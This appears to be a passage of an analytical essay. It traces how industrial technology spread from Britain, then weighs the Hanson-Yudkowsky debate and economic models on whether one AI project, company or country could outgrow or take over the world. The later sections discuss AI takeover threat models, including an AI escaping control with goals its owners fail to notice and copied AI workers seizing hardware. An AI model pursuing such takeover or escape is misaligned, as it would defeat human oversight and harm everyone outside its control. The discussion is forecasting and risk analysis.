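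Parliament repealed the ban on exporting machinery in August 1843. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, part of the official record of debates, gives the case for repeal. A customs official named Deane had told an inquiry in 1824 that people were evading the law in countless ways, and seventeen years later he still thought so. When officers seized part of a machine, it was worthless without the rest, so the owners could often buy it back for almost nothing and then export it. The list of banned machines was also out of date and omitted some of the newest and most valuable ones. In the House of Lords, according to Hansard, Lord Dalhousie quoted a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle by shipping it in pieces.

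The Commons speech also included an estimate of what the ban cost foreigners. Before they had machine makers of their own, they relied on smugglers and paid about 50% more than British manufacturers. By 1843 they could buy machines of equal quality from Belgian and other makers for 20% to 30% more than the British price. Repeal would save them only 5% to 10% of the British price, because they would have to pay transport and import duty on British machines. Machinery accounted for no more than about 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so by this estimate the ban added at most half a percent to the cost of foreign goods. The calculation leaves out the years when foreigners could not get good machines at any price or did not know how to run the ones they had.

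Ministers who wanted to repeal the ban on exporting machinery had an incentive to call it useless. Lord Stanhope, who opposed them, noticed that they also promised a large increase in exports, which would be odd if machines were already leaving freely. He thought the government could have stopped much of the smuggling by making machine makers report their customers. That might have worked for a while, but it would not have affected the Belgian works, which the ban had helped by keeping British competitors out of foreign markets. Hansard's *exportation of machinery* records an earlier speech with the complaint that British firms could not fill £20,000 of orders while their best workers were leaving to make the same machines abroad.

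So a leading country that tries to block diffusion can raise its followers' costs and perhaps delay them, but it may also create a rival industry. Nobody knows how fast British machines would have spread without the bans, so we can't tell how long any delay lasted. But the bans can't explain most of the lag in much of the world, because many countries didn't get mechanical spinning until long after 1843, when anyone with enough money could order the machines from Lancashire.

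### When machines arrived and how much people used them

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017; journal version 2018) is the most thorough measurement of these lags. It covers 25 technologies, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, in up to 139 countries. It tracks each technology by how much a country produced with it (tons of steel from electric furnaces, for example) or how many machines the country had.

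Comin and Mestieri separate the date a technology arrived from how heavily people went on to use it. They can do this because the graph of a technology's use over time has much the same shape everywhere. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If one country starts later than another, its curve lies further to the right, and if it makes less use of the technology in the long run, its curve lies lower. After allowing for national income and for trends that affect all technologies, the logarithm of use in year $t$ is roughly

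$$a + bt + c\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. The logarithm rises very fast just after the technology arrives, in year $\tau + D$, and then slows down. A country whose use is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently, even if nobody recorded the first machine. The height of the curve, $a$, gives the intensity of use once they have corrected it for the late start. They estimate $b$ and $c$ mainly from the long records of the United States, Britain and France, then find the $D$ and $a$ that best fit each other country.

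This works only if the data include the early, curved part of the graph. Of 1,841 combinations of country and technology, 65% gave plausible and reasonably precise lags. The average lag was 42 years after invention, but it fell greatly over time, as this selection shows. The last two columns give the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a tenth of countries had lags shorter than the first figure and a tenth had lags longer than the second.

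| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 | 171 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 | 180 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 12 | 114 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
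| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The table exaggerates the decline a little. The data end around the turn of this century, so a technology invented in 1973 could not have shown a lag of much more than 30 years. Still, mobile phones reached nearly every country within a few decades, unlike cotton mills.

Comin and Mestieri also find that adoption lags converged between "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, and the rest. The lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries, and 1.1% shorter elsewhere, for each year later that a technology was invented. On these trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years after it reached Western ones. For a technology invented in 1983, the difference was three or four years.

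While adoption lags shrank, the gap in intensity of use widened. The average country used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries did, even after allowing for its lower income. The figure was 83% for cotton spindles and 75% for steamships, but 34% for telephones, 27% for cars and 47% for the internet. Outside the West, intensity fell by about half a percent for each year later that a technology was invented. This trend is much looser than the one in lags, and the date of invention explains only about a ninth of the variation in non-Western intensity. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that a single drop around 1860 could produce a similar pattern, though a continuous decline fits better. When they let demand for new technology rise faster than income, intensity still fell by 0.44% for each later year of invention.

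They then put both trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the Great Divergence would follow. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. In the model, it grows by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters as much. This result is more impressive because the estimation did not force the model to match incomes. However, it depends on the assumption that these 25 technologies are typical of the others.

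In the simulation, differences in how long technologies took to arrive account for about half of the income divergence up to 1900. After that they favour poorer countries, because new technologies were arriving sooner and sooner. If the intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level everywhere, the ratio of incomes between richer and poorer countries would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. Incomes therefore diverged in the twentieth century because poorer countries had the new technologies but used them relatively little.

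This qualifies any argument that a growth mode has spread because its machines are everywhere, since a country with only a few thousand telephones counts as having adopted the telephone. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. In their model, the divergence could reflect taxes, bad roads, expensive credit, interest groups that obstruct a technology, or the small number of firms able to use it.

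### Japan's technical books

One possible obstacle is that people could not read about the new techniques. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, tested this idea on Japan, the first non-Western country to industrialize. They searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on industry, technology, commerce, agriculture and applied science. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

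Japanese readers were not much better off. Only eight Western technical books were translated into Japanese between 1500 and 1860. The lord of Satsuma acquired an English book on cotton spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read only Dutch and not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year. Ishikawa's mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

Translation was hard partly because Japanese had no words for much of what the books described. The government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger dictionary followed in 1871. Translators made up new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message". About 100 new words entered Japanese each year before the 1860s, and more than 1,000 a year after the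 second dictionary. A private publisher had little reason to pay for this work, since competitors could paraphrase a translation as soon as it came out. At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government at some point.

The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. The 1890 total was higher than the number that had existed in 1870 in any European language except English and French. At almost the same time, manufactures rose from about a fifth of Japan's exports in 1883, twenty-five years after the country had opened to trade, to around 60% by 1896.

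Many things were changing in Japan in the 1880s, so Juhász and colleagues compared growth across industries. They collected 460 English technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and used software to compare the vocabulary of each industry's manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn was closest to the patents, while lead, spices and charcoal were among the furthest away. If access to British techniques drove growth, the industries closest to the patents should have grown fastest, but only in places where people could read about those techniques.

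From the early 1880s to the late 1900s, Japanese industries whose scores were one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. The export figure is so large partly because many of these industries started from almost nothing. Between 1875 and 1880, high-scoring industries in Japan had grown more slowly than others. The relationship between score and growth turned positive around 1890 and was statistically significant by 1895.

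In regions without a large technical literature, exports grew more slowly in the industries that could have learned most from Britain. Outside Japan and the regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the four languages with the most technical books, each standard deviation increase in how much an industry could have learned from Britain was associated with export growth about 7 percentage points a year slower. In the regions that spoke those four languages, the relationship was 7.8 points more favourable, which leaves it slightly above zero. The evidence that technical books went with rapid growth in these industries therefore comes overwhelmingly from Japan, since in the parts of Europe and its settler colonies with many such books, these industries only kept pace with others.

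This is a good natural experiment by the standards of economic history, because Japan's access to knowledge changed very suddenly, but it covers only one country. The scores measure how much an industry could learn from Britain, not which books Japanese manufacturers read. Any other change that helped high-scoring industries after about 1885 would produce the same result. Schooling is an obvious candidate. It became compulsory in 1872, and 91% of boys were enrolled by 1890, so the first large group of educated workers was reaching the factories at about the same time as the books. The government had also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and sent students abroad. Juhász and colleagues regard these as complements to the books, which seems right, but it makes the separate effect of the books hard to isolate.

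### Access to knowledge in Britain and France

France had plenty of technical books and its own inventors but still fell behind Britain. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, estimate how much of this gap was due to the time it took to learn enough to invent something. In their model, would-be inventors must spend part of their working time acquiring skills before they can do research. They need less time where apprenticeships are good, scientific societies are active and books are easy to find.

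Nobody recorded these costs, so they inferred them from about 12,500 British patents and 11,000 French ones. The model's estimate of the cost of the necessary knowledge in a field is low if a country produced many inventions there, given its population, the size of the market and the help inventors could get from related fields. They identified related fields from inventors who patented in more than one. For example, when someone patented a pump and later a steam engine, that was slight evidence that knowledge of pumps helped people understand engines.

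On this measure, it was easier to become an inventor in Britain in about 80% of fields. After adjusting for France's population, which was twice as large, the researchers found Britain ahead in about half. As a check, they counted English and French books on each subject. Fields where the model gives Britain a greater advantage tend to have more books in English relative to French, but the books explain only about 4% of the differences between fields. The estimates of how hard it was to become an inventor therefore depend heavily on the model being right.

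They then simulated two economies that begin with the same technology and differ only in these costs and in population. Without any contact, the British economy grows about 1 percentage point a year faster than the French one for the first two decades, and about 0.3 points faster after four. When each can use the other's techniques, Britain's advantage starts at about half a point, falls to 0.1 after three decades and then slowly disappears. Added up over 40 years, these differences mean the British economy would have gained something like 40% on the French one without contact, but only about 10% with it, which gives a rough idea of how much copying helped France.

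Nearly all of this reduction comes from French producers using British techniques. British discoveries did little to help French inventors make their own. A follower can apparently keep up fairly well by using the leader's machines, even without learning to invent as the leader does.

Rosenberger and colleagues compare the half-point advantage with the actual difference in industrial growth, which was 0.6 to 1.2 points a year between 1815 and the 1860s. This comparison is too favorable to the model, because if the simulation begins around 1770, its advantage has shrunk to 0.1 points by 1800, well before the real gap was measurable. They do say their figure is a lower bound, because the model makes Britain as dependent on French techniques as France was on British ones. But France also had a revolution and a long series of wars, and access to knowledge was clearly not Britain's only advantage.

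### The lags in doublings

The table below converts these lags into doublings of the leader's economy. It uses the British growth rates given earlier, which rose from an annual 1.2% before 1800 to 2% after 1830. For the 1983 technologies, it uses 3%, roughly the American rate.

| Lag | Years | Doublings of the leader's output |
|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's first water-powered mill (1771) to Slater's (1790) | 19 | 0.3 |
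| Spinning mule (1779) to Ishikawa's mill in Japan (1867) | 88 | 2.2 |
| Spinning mule to its arrival in the average country (about 1909) | 130 | 3.4 |
| Western to non-Western countries, technologies of 1820 | 42 | 1.2 |
| Western to non-Western countries, technologies of 1983 | 3 to 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Even cotton spinning, which spread slowly, reached other countries before Britain's output had doubled four times. In the earlier example, a leader with 5% of the world's people needed a lead of about four doublings in output per head to produce half of world output. Britain had less than 5%, so it would have needed a larger lead. Much of its growth also came from population, so its output per head doubled fewer times than the table suggests. This is a large part of why Britain never came close to producing most of the world's goods.

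However, a follower can be slightly behind the leader's economy as a whole but far behind its newest industry. Nineteen years was a third of the time the British economy took to double, but British cotton output grew several-fold in those years.

The lags in the table also measure only the time until a technology arrives, and a follower may need much longer to reach the leader's level. According to figures that Juhász and colleagues cite, Japanese mills got 96% to 98% as much output from their equipment as British mills did by 1910, but the first Japanese mill had opened more than forty years earlier. Whole economies have taken even longer to catch up. In 2000, average income outside the West was about where Western income had been around 1900, a lag of a century, or nearly three doublings of income per head, when new technologies were arriving within a few years.

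Over two centuries, the arrival lag fell much faster than the doubling time of the leading economies, so faster growth did not by itself put followers further behind in getting new machines. The gap in how intensively they used those machines did not narrow in the same way. A country that uses the internet 47% as intensively as the West is about one doubling behind in use, however early it was connected.

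### Who managed to copy

The first countries to copy Britain needed people more than books. American mill owners shared Slater's language and lived among carpenters and blacksmiths who could make what he described. Relying on immigrants' knowledge worked best while the machines were simple. According to the commentary on Jeremy's research, as machines became more complicated, the useful knowledge moved from individual craftsmen to teams of specialists, and then into machine tools and drawings. A country that started late needed engineers who could read the drawings and enough money to buy machines that no immigrant could build from memory.

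Independence helped countries industrialize, but so did the ability to raise taxes. Parliament had banned new steel furnaces and certain kinds of ironworks in the American colonies in 1750, and the United States could ignore such laws after 1783. Japan was also independent, but treaties with the Western powers kept its tariffs at around 5% until the end of the nineteenth century, so its industries took off without the protection that many later governments considered essential. The Japanese government could still raise taxes and decide how to spend them. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of the teaching and translation, and Juhász and colleagues estimate that by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China. China was independent too, and some of its officials also wanted Western technology, but paying for schools like Japan's would have left its government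 with little money for anything else.

In several ways, India had easier access to industrial technology than Japan did. After 1843 Indian businessmen could buy the best British machines, and the mills of Bombay hired managers from Lancashire. Educated Indians could read English, which had one of the largest technical literatures in the world. But only about 6% of Indians could read at all in 1911, and the colonial government had little interest in training engineers to compete with British firms. India's railway network was among the longest in the world, but it kept buying nearly all its locomotives from Britain. Japan also imported locomotives at first, but was building most of its own by the First World War.

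Juhász and colleagues tested whether being a British colony affected their results and found no significant effect. But their method compares industries within the same region, so it would miss a policy that held back all of a colony's industries equally. The comparison of India with Japan suggests that colonial rule did harm mainly because nobody in charge wanted local people to master the technology. Machines reached India and people used them, but far fewer people learned to build or improve them than in Japan.

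A determined government could also waste the opportunity. After 1949 China's Communist leaders copied Japan's approach, using Soviet books instead of British ones. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. But in 1961, after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, average income was barely higher than in 1950. Sustained rapid growth began only after Mao's death in 1976.

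## What a handful of past transitions can say about the next one

Most countries got industrial machines before the leader's economy had doubled more than a few times. In June 2008 Hanson argued that we can use such history to predict who will gain when growth next speeds up. His post *Outside View of Singularity* ("singularity" is his word for a transition) uses a distinction that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993. A forecaster who takes the inside view works through the details of the case, while one who takes the outside view looks up how similar cases turned out. Hanson thinks people rely far too much on the inside view because they forget how quickly errors accumulate in a long chain of reasoning.

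He starts from four transitions: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming and of industry. In a post the day before, he had claimed that early adopters gained on everyone else, but that their gains seemed to get smaller with each transition. He now suggests three reasons: the economy doubles in fewer generations, people share information better, and economic interdependence spans larger areas. He considers the last two trends fairly robust. He concludes that the next transition should bring "only a moderate amount of inequality", and that we should not expect an AI in somebody's basement to take over the world.

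"Moderate" here includes large inequalities. Later that year, in the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined companies racing to build emulations, working computer copies of human brains. He thought the winners might make Bill Gates look poor, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. His argument is therefore against a singleton, and someone who accepts all of it could still expect one country to become that dominant.

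### Why later leaders might gain less

Hanson assumes that first movers keep their advantage for some fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. For example, suppose they keep it for one full doubling time, a generation lasts 25 years, and the leaders' families leave 0.1% more descendants per generation than other families.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Leaders' relative gain in one doubling |
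|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 10,000 | about 22,000 times |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 1.04 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | 1.0006 times |

A tiny advantage was enough for one lineage of hunters to replace all the others, but the same advantage would do almost nothing for a family of industrialists. Hanson thinks output might double every month after the next transition, or about 300 times in a human generation.

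This explains why the descendants of British mill owners did not fill the world. It explains much less about who ends up with the world's output, because people can build up wealth within a generation. A mill owner, for example, could reinvest profits every year. The calculation also assumes that the advantage per generation stayed the same, but growth per generation rose from 0.007% among hunters to about 2% among farmers, and industrial output more than triples in 25 years. Each time a group using the new mode doubles its output, its output relative to that of people still using the old mode nearly doubles too, however many generations that takes.

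The argument could also reverse, since Hanson warns that it is sensitive to changes in generation times. His IEEE Spectrum article describes machine workers that could be copied. The first machine with a human-level mind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers would train a few machines intensively and copy the best. If each round of copying counts as a generation and takes a day, a month-long doubling would contain 30 generations, nearly as many as a doubling in the farming era. If copying took an hour, it would contain 720, and the 0.1% advantage would double the leaders' relative numbers each month.

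Each copy needs a computer to run on, so copies can multiply faster than the supply of chips only if their owner takes over computers that other people were using. Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, thought this might happen. In his scenario, the first company to emulate brains copies a few experts who share an ideology. Millions of copies with identical aims replace thousands of specialists for hire and buy up much of the world's existing hardware. Hanson doubted that the copies would cooperate so well, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman replied that the company could keep resetting them to saved versions and have earlier copies test later ones. Hanson's doubt is based on how humans behave, so it applies less to AI systems that aren't copied from brains.

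Better sharing of information should reduce the leaders' gains because outsiders who can learn a useful insight can survive and use it themselves. If one lineage cannot learn from another, the insight becomes common only as the people who have it replace the people who don't. Hanson adds that competitors who depend on each other are harder to displace. A company that buys parts from a rival loses something if it ruins that rival, and its suppliers gain when it does well.

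Both mechanisms seem real, but they can fail. Foragers and farmers in Europe lived close enough to learn from each other for centuries, and in most places the farmers still replaced the foragers. Indian spinners depended on foreign trade, and British factories put them out of work through that trade. Suppliers are protected only while the leader needs what they sell. If copied workers could make everything the leader used to buy, interdependence would protect suppliers much less than it did when Lancashire needed American cotton.

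### Whether the gains really shrank

Among the human cases, the spread of our species looks most like a takeover. Sixty thousand years ago, several kinds of human lived in Europe and Asia, including the Neanderthals in the west and the Denisovans further east. Our species spread from Africa, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared. The groups had interbred a little, so people with ancestry from outside Africa typically get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in New Guinea and nearby islands get a few per cent more from Denisovans.

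The ancestry figures do not show how the others disappeared. If newcomers outnumbered Neanderthals by fifty to one and the two groups mixed freely, their descendants would also have about 2% Neanderthal ancestry, even though neither group had driven the other out. Natural selection seems to have removed some Neanderthal DNA later, which makes the original proportions even harder to estimate.

A bigger problem with using this case to support Hanson's trend is that the winners did not move first. Hanson dates the start of the hunting mode to about 2 million years ago, and Neanderthals and modern humans shared the same ancestors for more than a million years after that. Neanderthals also hunted large animals, made stone tools and used fire. So one group of hunters replaced another very late in the hunting era, much as herders from the steppe later replaced many of Europe's first farmers. The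 main replacement also took perhaps 20,000 years, less than a tenth of the hunters' average doubling time.

The first humans' advantage from being first is much less clear. Other upright apes lived alongside them in Africa for roughly another million years, or four doublings, before dying out, and chimpanzees still exist.

Nor can we easily put the transitions on one scale, because the evidence for each comes in different units.

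| Transition | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Modern humans, outside Africa | About 98% of present ancestry |
| Farming | Anatolian farmers, in Europe | 70% to 100% of later farmers' ancestry |
| Farming | Near Eastern farmers, in Mexico before 1492 | No known ancestry or control |
| Industry | Britain | 9% of world output at its peak |
| Industry | Western Europe | About a third of world output at its peak |
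| Industry | Europeans and their former colonies | 84% of the world's land in 1914 |

If we take modern humans, Anatolian farmers and Britain as the successive leaders, their gains shrink from one to the next, as Hanson says. But if we compare territory, gains seem to have grown between farming and industry, because the first farmers never reached most of the world, while Europeans came to control most of its land. Hanson's best example of interdependence is that Britain gained less on Western Europe than Western Europe gained on outsiders, but this is true only for some dates.

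Measuring the lags in doublings gives a fairer comparison. The Near East was between one and six doublings ahead of other centres of farming, whereas cotton spinning reached other countries after 0.3 to 3.4 doublings of Britain's output. The industrial lags look shorter, which favours Hanson, but the ranges overlap. The farming figures also mostly measure how long other people took to invent farming independently, while the cotton figures measure how long they took to copy spinning.

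By November 2008 Hanson was making a simpler, more defensible claim. Life had eliminated all trace of any rival form of life on Earth, and humans had gained an enormous lead over other animals, but farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to how well information leaked, because a chimpanzee cannot copy a human invention but a neighbouring tribe or country often can. This claim requires only that leads were smaller in the later two transitions than in the earlier two, so it doesn't require us to rank farming against industry. The forecast for AI then depends on whether information about it will leak as it did for farming and industry.

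### Farming, industry and self-improving AI

Yudkowsky objected that a trend may not continue once its cause changes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In 2008 he would not have bet against the trend continuing to 2015. But human engineers produced it, and they all thought at about the same speed. If machines that thought a million times faster took over their work, he saw no reason for the doubling time to stay the same.

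Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked well for problems that resemble many past ones, such as predicting when an ordinary project will finish. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket in advance because they understood all its parts. For something new and poorly understood, he thought we could only reason about causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one side. He put self-improving AI in this last group, so he did not claim he could derive a doubling time or a date.

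Haggstrom (2013) describes this as a difference in thinking styles, with Hanson preferring to find a past trend and extend it, and Yudkowsky preferring to explain how things work and deduce what follows. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to Hanson, says it is unclear what rule of inference would justify extending the trend. I think the reasons Hanson gives answer this objection. If information leaks more easily than it used to, and will continue to, we can expect leaders to gain less. But then the forecast rests on those reasons, and the three or four data points add little.

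Hanson defended his comparison of AI with farming and industry with the example of a hammer. Its weight and volume matter if we want to carry it in a toolkit, and its colour and texture matter if we want to hang it on a wall. Neither pair of features is more fundamental, and a comparison is good if it picks out features useful for the purpose.

Yudkowsky replied that for Hanson to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He gave the example of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. We could note that Socrates is human and that hemlock has killed other humans, or we could work out what the poison does to nerves and muscles. To group Socrates with other humans, we already need some idea of which similarities matter, and Yudkowsky wanted to see the reasoning behind Hanson's grouping.

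Hanson answered that his categories came from research on economic growth, and that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concept of optimization (roughly, the power to search for and hit small targets) on his own.

In June 2008, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's view, which he took to imply that the biggest accelerations should follow changes in the process of improvement itself, such as human culture, writing and science. Yet farming and industry sped up growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did, and writing didn't cause farming. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to explain how fast useful information accumulates, which may not show up in population or output for a long time. On this view, farming mattered because it put perhaps a hundred times as many human brains to work. The reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory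 much harder to check against history.

The two men also disagreed about Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson took this as a warning about small groups with a head start, because useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse to a self-improving AI. He asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier times something had taken over the world, by which he did not mean farming or industry.

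He seems to have meant the first self-copying molecule and the human brain. So he was also taking a kind of outside view, based on different cases. We should expect a new mode with many users if AI belongs with farming and industry, but one lineage leaving the rest behind if it belongs with life and human brains.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before. That is a large concession, though it concerns growth rates and not the size of leaders' gains. The series could also end undramatically, for example if the next speed-up were small.

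Hanson put the probability that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He thought Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10%. Even if every such takeover happened in worlds where the growth series had failed, Hanson's figures would imply that fewer than one in 25 of those worlds contained one. Neither man's estimate covers a gradual takeover, or a company or country that came to dominate through emulations, so neither gives the overall probability that economic power will concentrate.

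### Keeping AI secret

A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that farming and machinery were hard to hide. Anyone could watch a neighbour sow grain, and a competitor who bought a machine could take it apart. A company can, however, keep an AI program on its own server and sell only the results. The commenter thought even robots could carry the program without exposing it to copying if their hardware was tamper-proof.

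This is a good objection because information leaks are the strongest of Hanson's reasons. He had assumed something similar in the IEEE Spectrum article, where he wrote that strong security would presumably prevent bootleg copies of machine minds. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes from *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on emulations, Hanson wrote that the takeover scenario requires one team to find a very powerful way of designing AI systems and keep it secret from everyone else for long enough.

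In the debate, Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or more. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, partly because some of its scientists sympathized with communism, but it kept its secrets better from Germany. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets were impossible.

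That comparison sets an easy standard. Keeping a secret for six months gave little advantage when British output took decades to double, but if output doubled every month, it could put the leader ahead by a factor of 64. Hanson guessed that the leading emulation project was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead of its closest rival. He also thought that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the world economy might grow a million-fold in the two years after it began to double annually. At that rate, about ten doublings a year, a one-year lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of roughly a thousand, unless rivals caught up faster as growth sped up. Much of Hanson's argument therefore depends on his assumption that leads last a fixed fraction of a doubling time, and two past transitions give us little reason to rely on it.

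The objection overstates how easy it was to copy what people could see. Many of Europe's foragers lived near farms and never became farmers, and British machines were of limited use abroad without mechanics who could build and repair them. By contrast, outsiders cannot see how a piece of software works, but a thief who steals the whole program can run it at once, given enough computers. Rivals may also hire people who worked on it, or learn from its success that such a program is possible. Secrecy might therefore make the outcome less predictable, with its developer keeping a long lead if the secret holds and almost none if it gets out.

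### Counting to four

Even if leaders gained less from each successive transition, as Hanson's ranking implies, that is weak evidence of a trend. If the size of the gains had nothing to do with their date, three transitions would still fall in descending order one time in six, and four would do so one time in 24. Those odds would be mildly interesting if someone had chosen the measure of "gain" in advance, but nobody did, and the ranking changes with the measure.

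Counting takeovers does no better. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases when we have no other information. If something happened in $k$ out of $n$ cases, the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

No single society took over the world after the farming or industrial revolutions, so those two cases give a 1 in 4 probability of a takeover in the next transition. If we instead use the origin of life and the evolution of human brains, and count both as takeovers by one lineage, the probability is 3 in 4. All four cases together give 1 in 2. To get down to 1 in 100, we would need 98 transitions, all without a takeover.

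The agricultural and industrial revolutions each brought much faster growth without one society coming to rule the world, so faster growth does not have to end in a singleton. Putting the probability of a singleton after the next transition below 1% would require other evidence, because two cases are too few to support an estimate that low.

Hanson draws on ordinary innovation, where there are thousands of cases to study. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that a sudden takeover by one AI was possible but that many people overestimated its probability. For him, that probability depended on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. In every academic field, the few papers that get many citations account for a fairly small share of the total. The best locomotives since about 1800 also gained speed and efficiency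 in mostly small steps. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, was a bigger jump than smooth progress would predict, but he thought it was in line with other jumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

This evidence is much better than four data points, but it concerns a different kind of event. Hanson wrote in 2008 that most innovations leave the growth rate unchanged and that a few exceedingly rare ones change everything. Studies of locomotives are evidence about the common kind. He told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if researchers found important design differences between human brains and those of other primates, because he believed language and culture came from several modest improvements. If he is right, the human case counts a little against his view, because modest improvements were enough to produce one of the largest leads in the history of life.

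In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He based the estimate partly on an outside view of progress in AI, so the error counts somewhat against that method, though being wrong about when AI arrives doesn't show that he is wrong about who will gain from it.

Hanson's expectations about speed have become slightly less extreme. In 2008 he thought the next transition would take a few years at most and that output would then double every week to month. By 2023, according to a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the transition to take roughly a decade and output to then double every few months or faster. Under the later forecast, followers would have more time to react, and a lead of a given length would amount to fewer doublings.

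He has not changed his view of the takeover scenario. In *AI Risk Again*, from March 2023, he argued that ventures and innovations had always been small compared with the world economy, and that people who feared a sudden takeover were predicting a break with that pattern. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, also from 2023, he put the chance at "much less than one percent". He wrote that very large jumps in technology are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. The scenario requires all three at once, and it also requires the AI to become an agent with radically different goals without its owners noticing.

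If each of the three technological conditions had a one-in-twenty chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all three holding would be only one in 8,000. But they may not be independent, because a company that found a very large and general improvement would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret. The conditions about goals and inattentive owners matter only for an AI that escapes control, and a company or government whose AI did as instructed could still outgrow its rivals.

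## Economic models of one country or company outgrowing the world after AI

A country could come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than the others for long enough. Britain's growth advantage during the Industrial Revolution was too small and brief for that. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, asked in an August 2025 essay whether AI that could do all human work would give one country a larger and longer-lasting advantage. The essay is the most direct attempt to answer the question, though he called it speculative and tentative.

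### Why growth might keep speeding up

Today a country can use its output to buy more machines, but not to add many more workers. As machines accumulate, there are fewer people to run each one, so each new machine adds less output. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, would remove this limit once it also had capable robots to control. A company could then spend its income on chips and robots that did the work of new employees, and use the extra output to buy still more of them.

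This loop alone would make the economy grow fast, but at a constant rate. Suppose that $1 of machines, including those that replace workers, makes $1 of output a year. If owners reinvest 30% of the output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows 20% a year indefinitely. Better technology would make growth accelerate. If new designs let $1 of machines make $2 of output a year, growth rises to 50%. AI workers would develop those designs, and a larger economy could run more AI workers, so larger economies would grow faster and growth would be superexponential.

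Most economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, for example, has estimated that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. But he assumed that AI could profitably take over only about one task in twenty, so we can learn little from his estimate about AI that can do everything.

A more relevant doubt comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed that growth can end up limited by the tasks machines can't do, however cheap everything else becomes. If an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI does nine tenths of them for free, every worker can move to the remaining tenth. Output then rises tenfold and stops growing. The law might reserve some of the remaining tasks for people, or customers might want a person to do them. New ideas also tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Factories and power stations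 take time to build, and physical experiments take time to run, however clever their designers are.

Economists who assume full automation get very different answers. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek calculated that fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, could produce runaway growth within six years. The two camps disagree mostly about how much work AI will take over and how soon, and less about what would happen if AI did all of it.

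### The 50% threshold

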